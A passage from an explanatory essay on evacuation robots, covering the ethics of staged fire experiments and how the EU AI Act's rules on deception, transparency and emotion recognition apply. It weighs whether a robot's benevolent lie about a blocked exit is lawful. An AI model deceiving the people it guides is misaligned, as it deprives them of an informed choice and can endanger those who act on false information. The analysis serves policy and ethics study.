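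Knowing who set the goal matters most to people who disagree with it. If the operator has told the robot to empty the building as fast as possible, staff who look after disabled colleagues need to know that before a fire, while they can still ask for a change.

Signs work only for people who read them, and Wagner's principle about communicating with many kinds of people should apply to signs too. A receptionist could also take seven or eight seconds to say, "If there's a fire, a robot may tell you which way is clear. You don't have to follow it." This informs the visitor, but walking past the desk afterwards is weak evidence that she consents, because she has to pass it to attend her meeting.

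### Smoke without a fire

Researchers who study evacuation robots face the same questions about their own conduct. The volunteers in the smoke experiment had agreed to complete a survey and read a magazine article, but they had not agreed to be exposed to a smoke alarm.

Wagner says that if a staged emergency is convincing, someone may panic and get hurt, but if it isn't, the researchers can't be sure that the results apply to real fires. He finds it difficult to design a convincing emergency that endangers nobody and satisfies an institutional review board, the committee that checks the ethics of research. Word of the experiment also spreads quickly at a university, so he advises researchers to finish within a few days and nights if they can.

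The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. A smoky hallway would probably alarm most students for a minute or two, but it could be much worse for someone who has survived a fire. Researchers could identify such people without giving away the plan by including a question about fires in a longer health questionnaire.

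The argument that no honest method would work is fairly strong here, since people followed robots far less often in simulations than in real buildings. But it justifies deception only in experiments that need a real building. Wagner recommends testing many ideas in simulation or virtual reality first, then trying the most promising ones in a few realistic experiments. This also limits how many people researchers have to deceive.

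Debriefing can correct the false belief about the fire, but participants then know that an alarm on campus may be part of an experiment, and they may tell their friends. Researchers should therefore tell them to treat every later alarm as real. People in the building who did not volunteer may also hear the alarm. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) acknowledges the support of the university's Fire Safety Office. Any such experiment needs fire officers who know that the smoke is artificial and can stop the test if a real fire starts.

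### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation and deception since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 5 covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else.

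The lie about the north exit meets every condition except harm, as long as the southern route is safe. So the Act doesn't prohibit a benevolent lie just because it is a lie. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The chatbot is not prohibited, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The guidelines also allow open persuasion that respects people's autonomy, which would include a true fire warning.

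The same lie could be illegal if the operator knew that the robot had no information about the southern stairs, because serious harm would then be reasonably likely. An overstatement might also be banned if it led the visitor's colleague to stay in his room and die. A court would first have to decide whether an imprecise phrase was a deceptive technique, and that could depend on what the designer knew about people listening nearby.

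The Act's recitals, which explain its rules, say that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, if the treatment follows medical standards and the patient has explicitly consented. The rehabilitation system that understated patients' effort might qualify for this exemption if the patients had agreed to something like authorised deception.

A separate duty requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. The law firm COBALT (2026) confirms that this and the other transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, although an amending regulation postponed other deadlines in the Act. The duties are meant to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026).

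Providers needn't inform people if it is obvious that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission (2026) devotes part of its July guidelines to this exception, and RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, mentions systems that only trained health professionals use. A fire team that has trained with a robot is in a similar position, and the visitor can probably see that a machine with lights and pointing arms isn't a person. But a lifelike voice from a loudspeaker isn't obviously AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that people must get the information clearly, and no later than the first interaction. The loudspeaker could begin with "Automated fire warning", which takes about a second to say.

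This duty requires much less than the table above. A robot can meet it by making clear that it is a machine, without revealing its aim, its method, its uncertainty or who set its goal.

Operators have further obligations if their robot tries to read people's feelings. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include data about how a person behaves. A robot that judged from the visitor's face whether she was panicking would fit the definition, and one that inferred from her gait that she was looking for somebody might fit it too. The operator would generally have to tell people about it. The Act also prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces, except for medical and safety reasons. The operator of an evacuation robot could probably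 rely on the exception during a fire, but not if the employer also used the robot to monitor staff for boredom.

The Act excludes AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, so a university's evacuation robot may fall outside it. It also excludes testing a product before it goes on sale, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. A company that tested a future product by setting off a surprise alarm in an occupied office couldn't rely on that exclusion. For real-world tests, the Act defines informed consent as agreement given after people have learned everything relevant to their decision to take part, which would be hard to reconcile with a surprise alarm.

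Many of the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems will apply later than planned (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport. An evacuation robot might face stricter rules in a railway station than in an office, even if a fire were equally dangerous in both places.

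The engineering association IEEE has a project called P7008 on ethically driven nudging by robots and other autonomous systems. Its description defines nudges as overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This definition is broader than Thaler and Sunstein's and would include both the lie about the exit and the lit path. IEEE standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Even without a standard, a building's owner could use the contract for the robots to forbid them to say anything that conflicts with their own map. The contract could also require a record of every message, so that people can find out after a fire what the robots told them and why.
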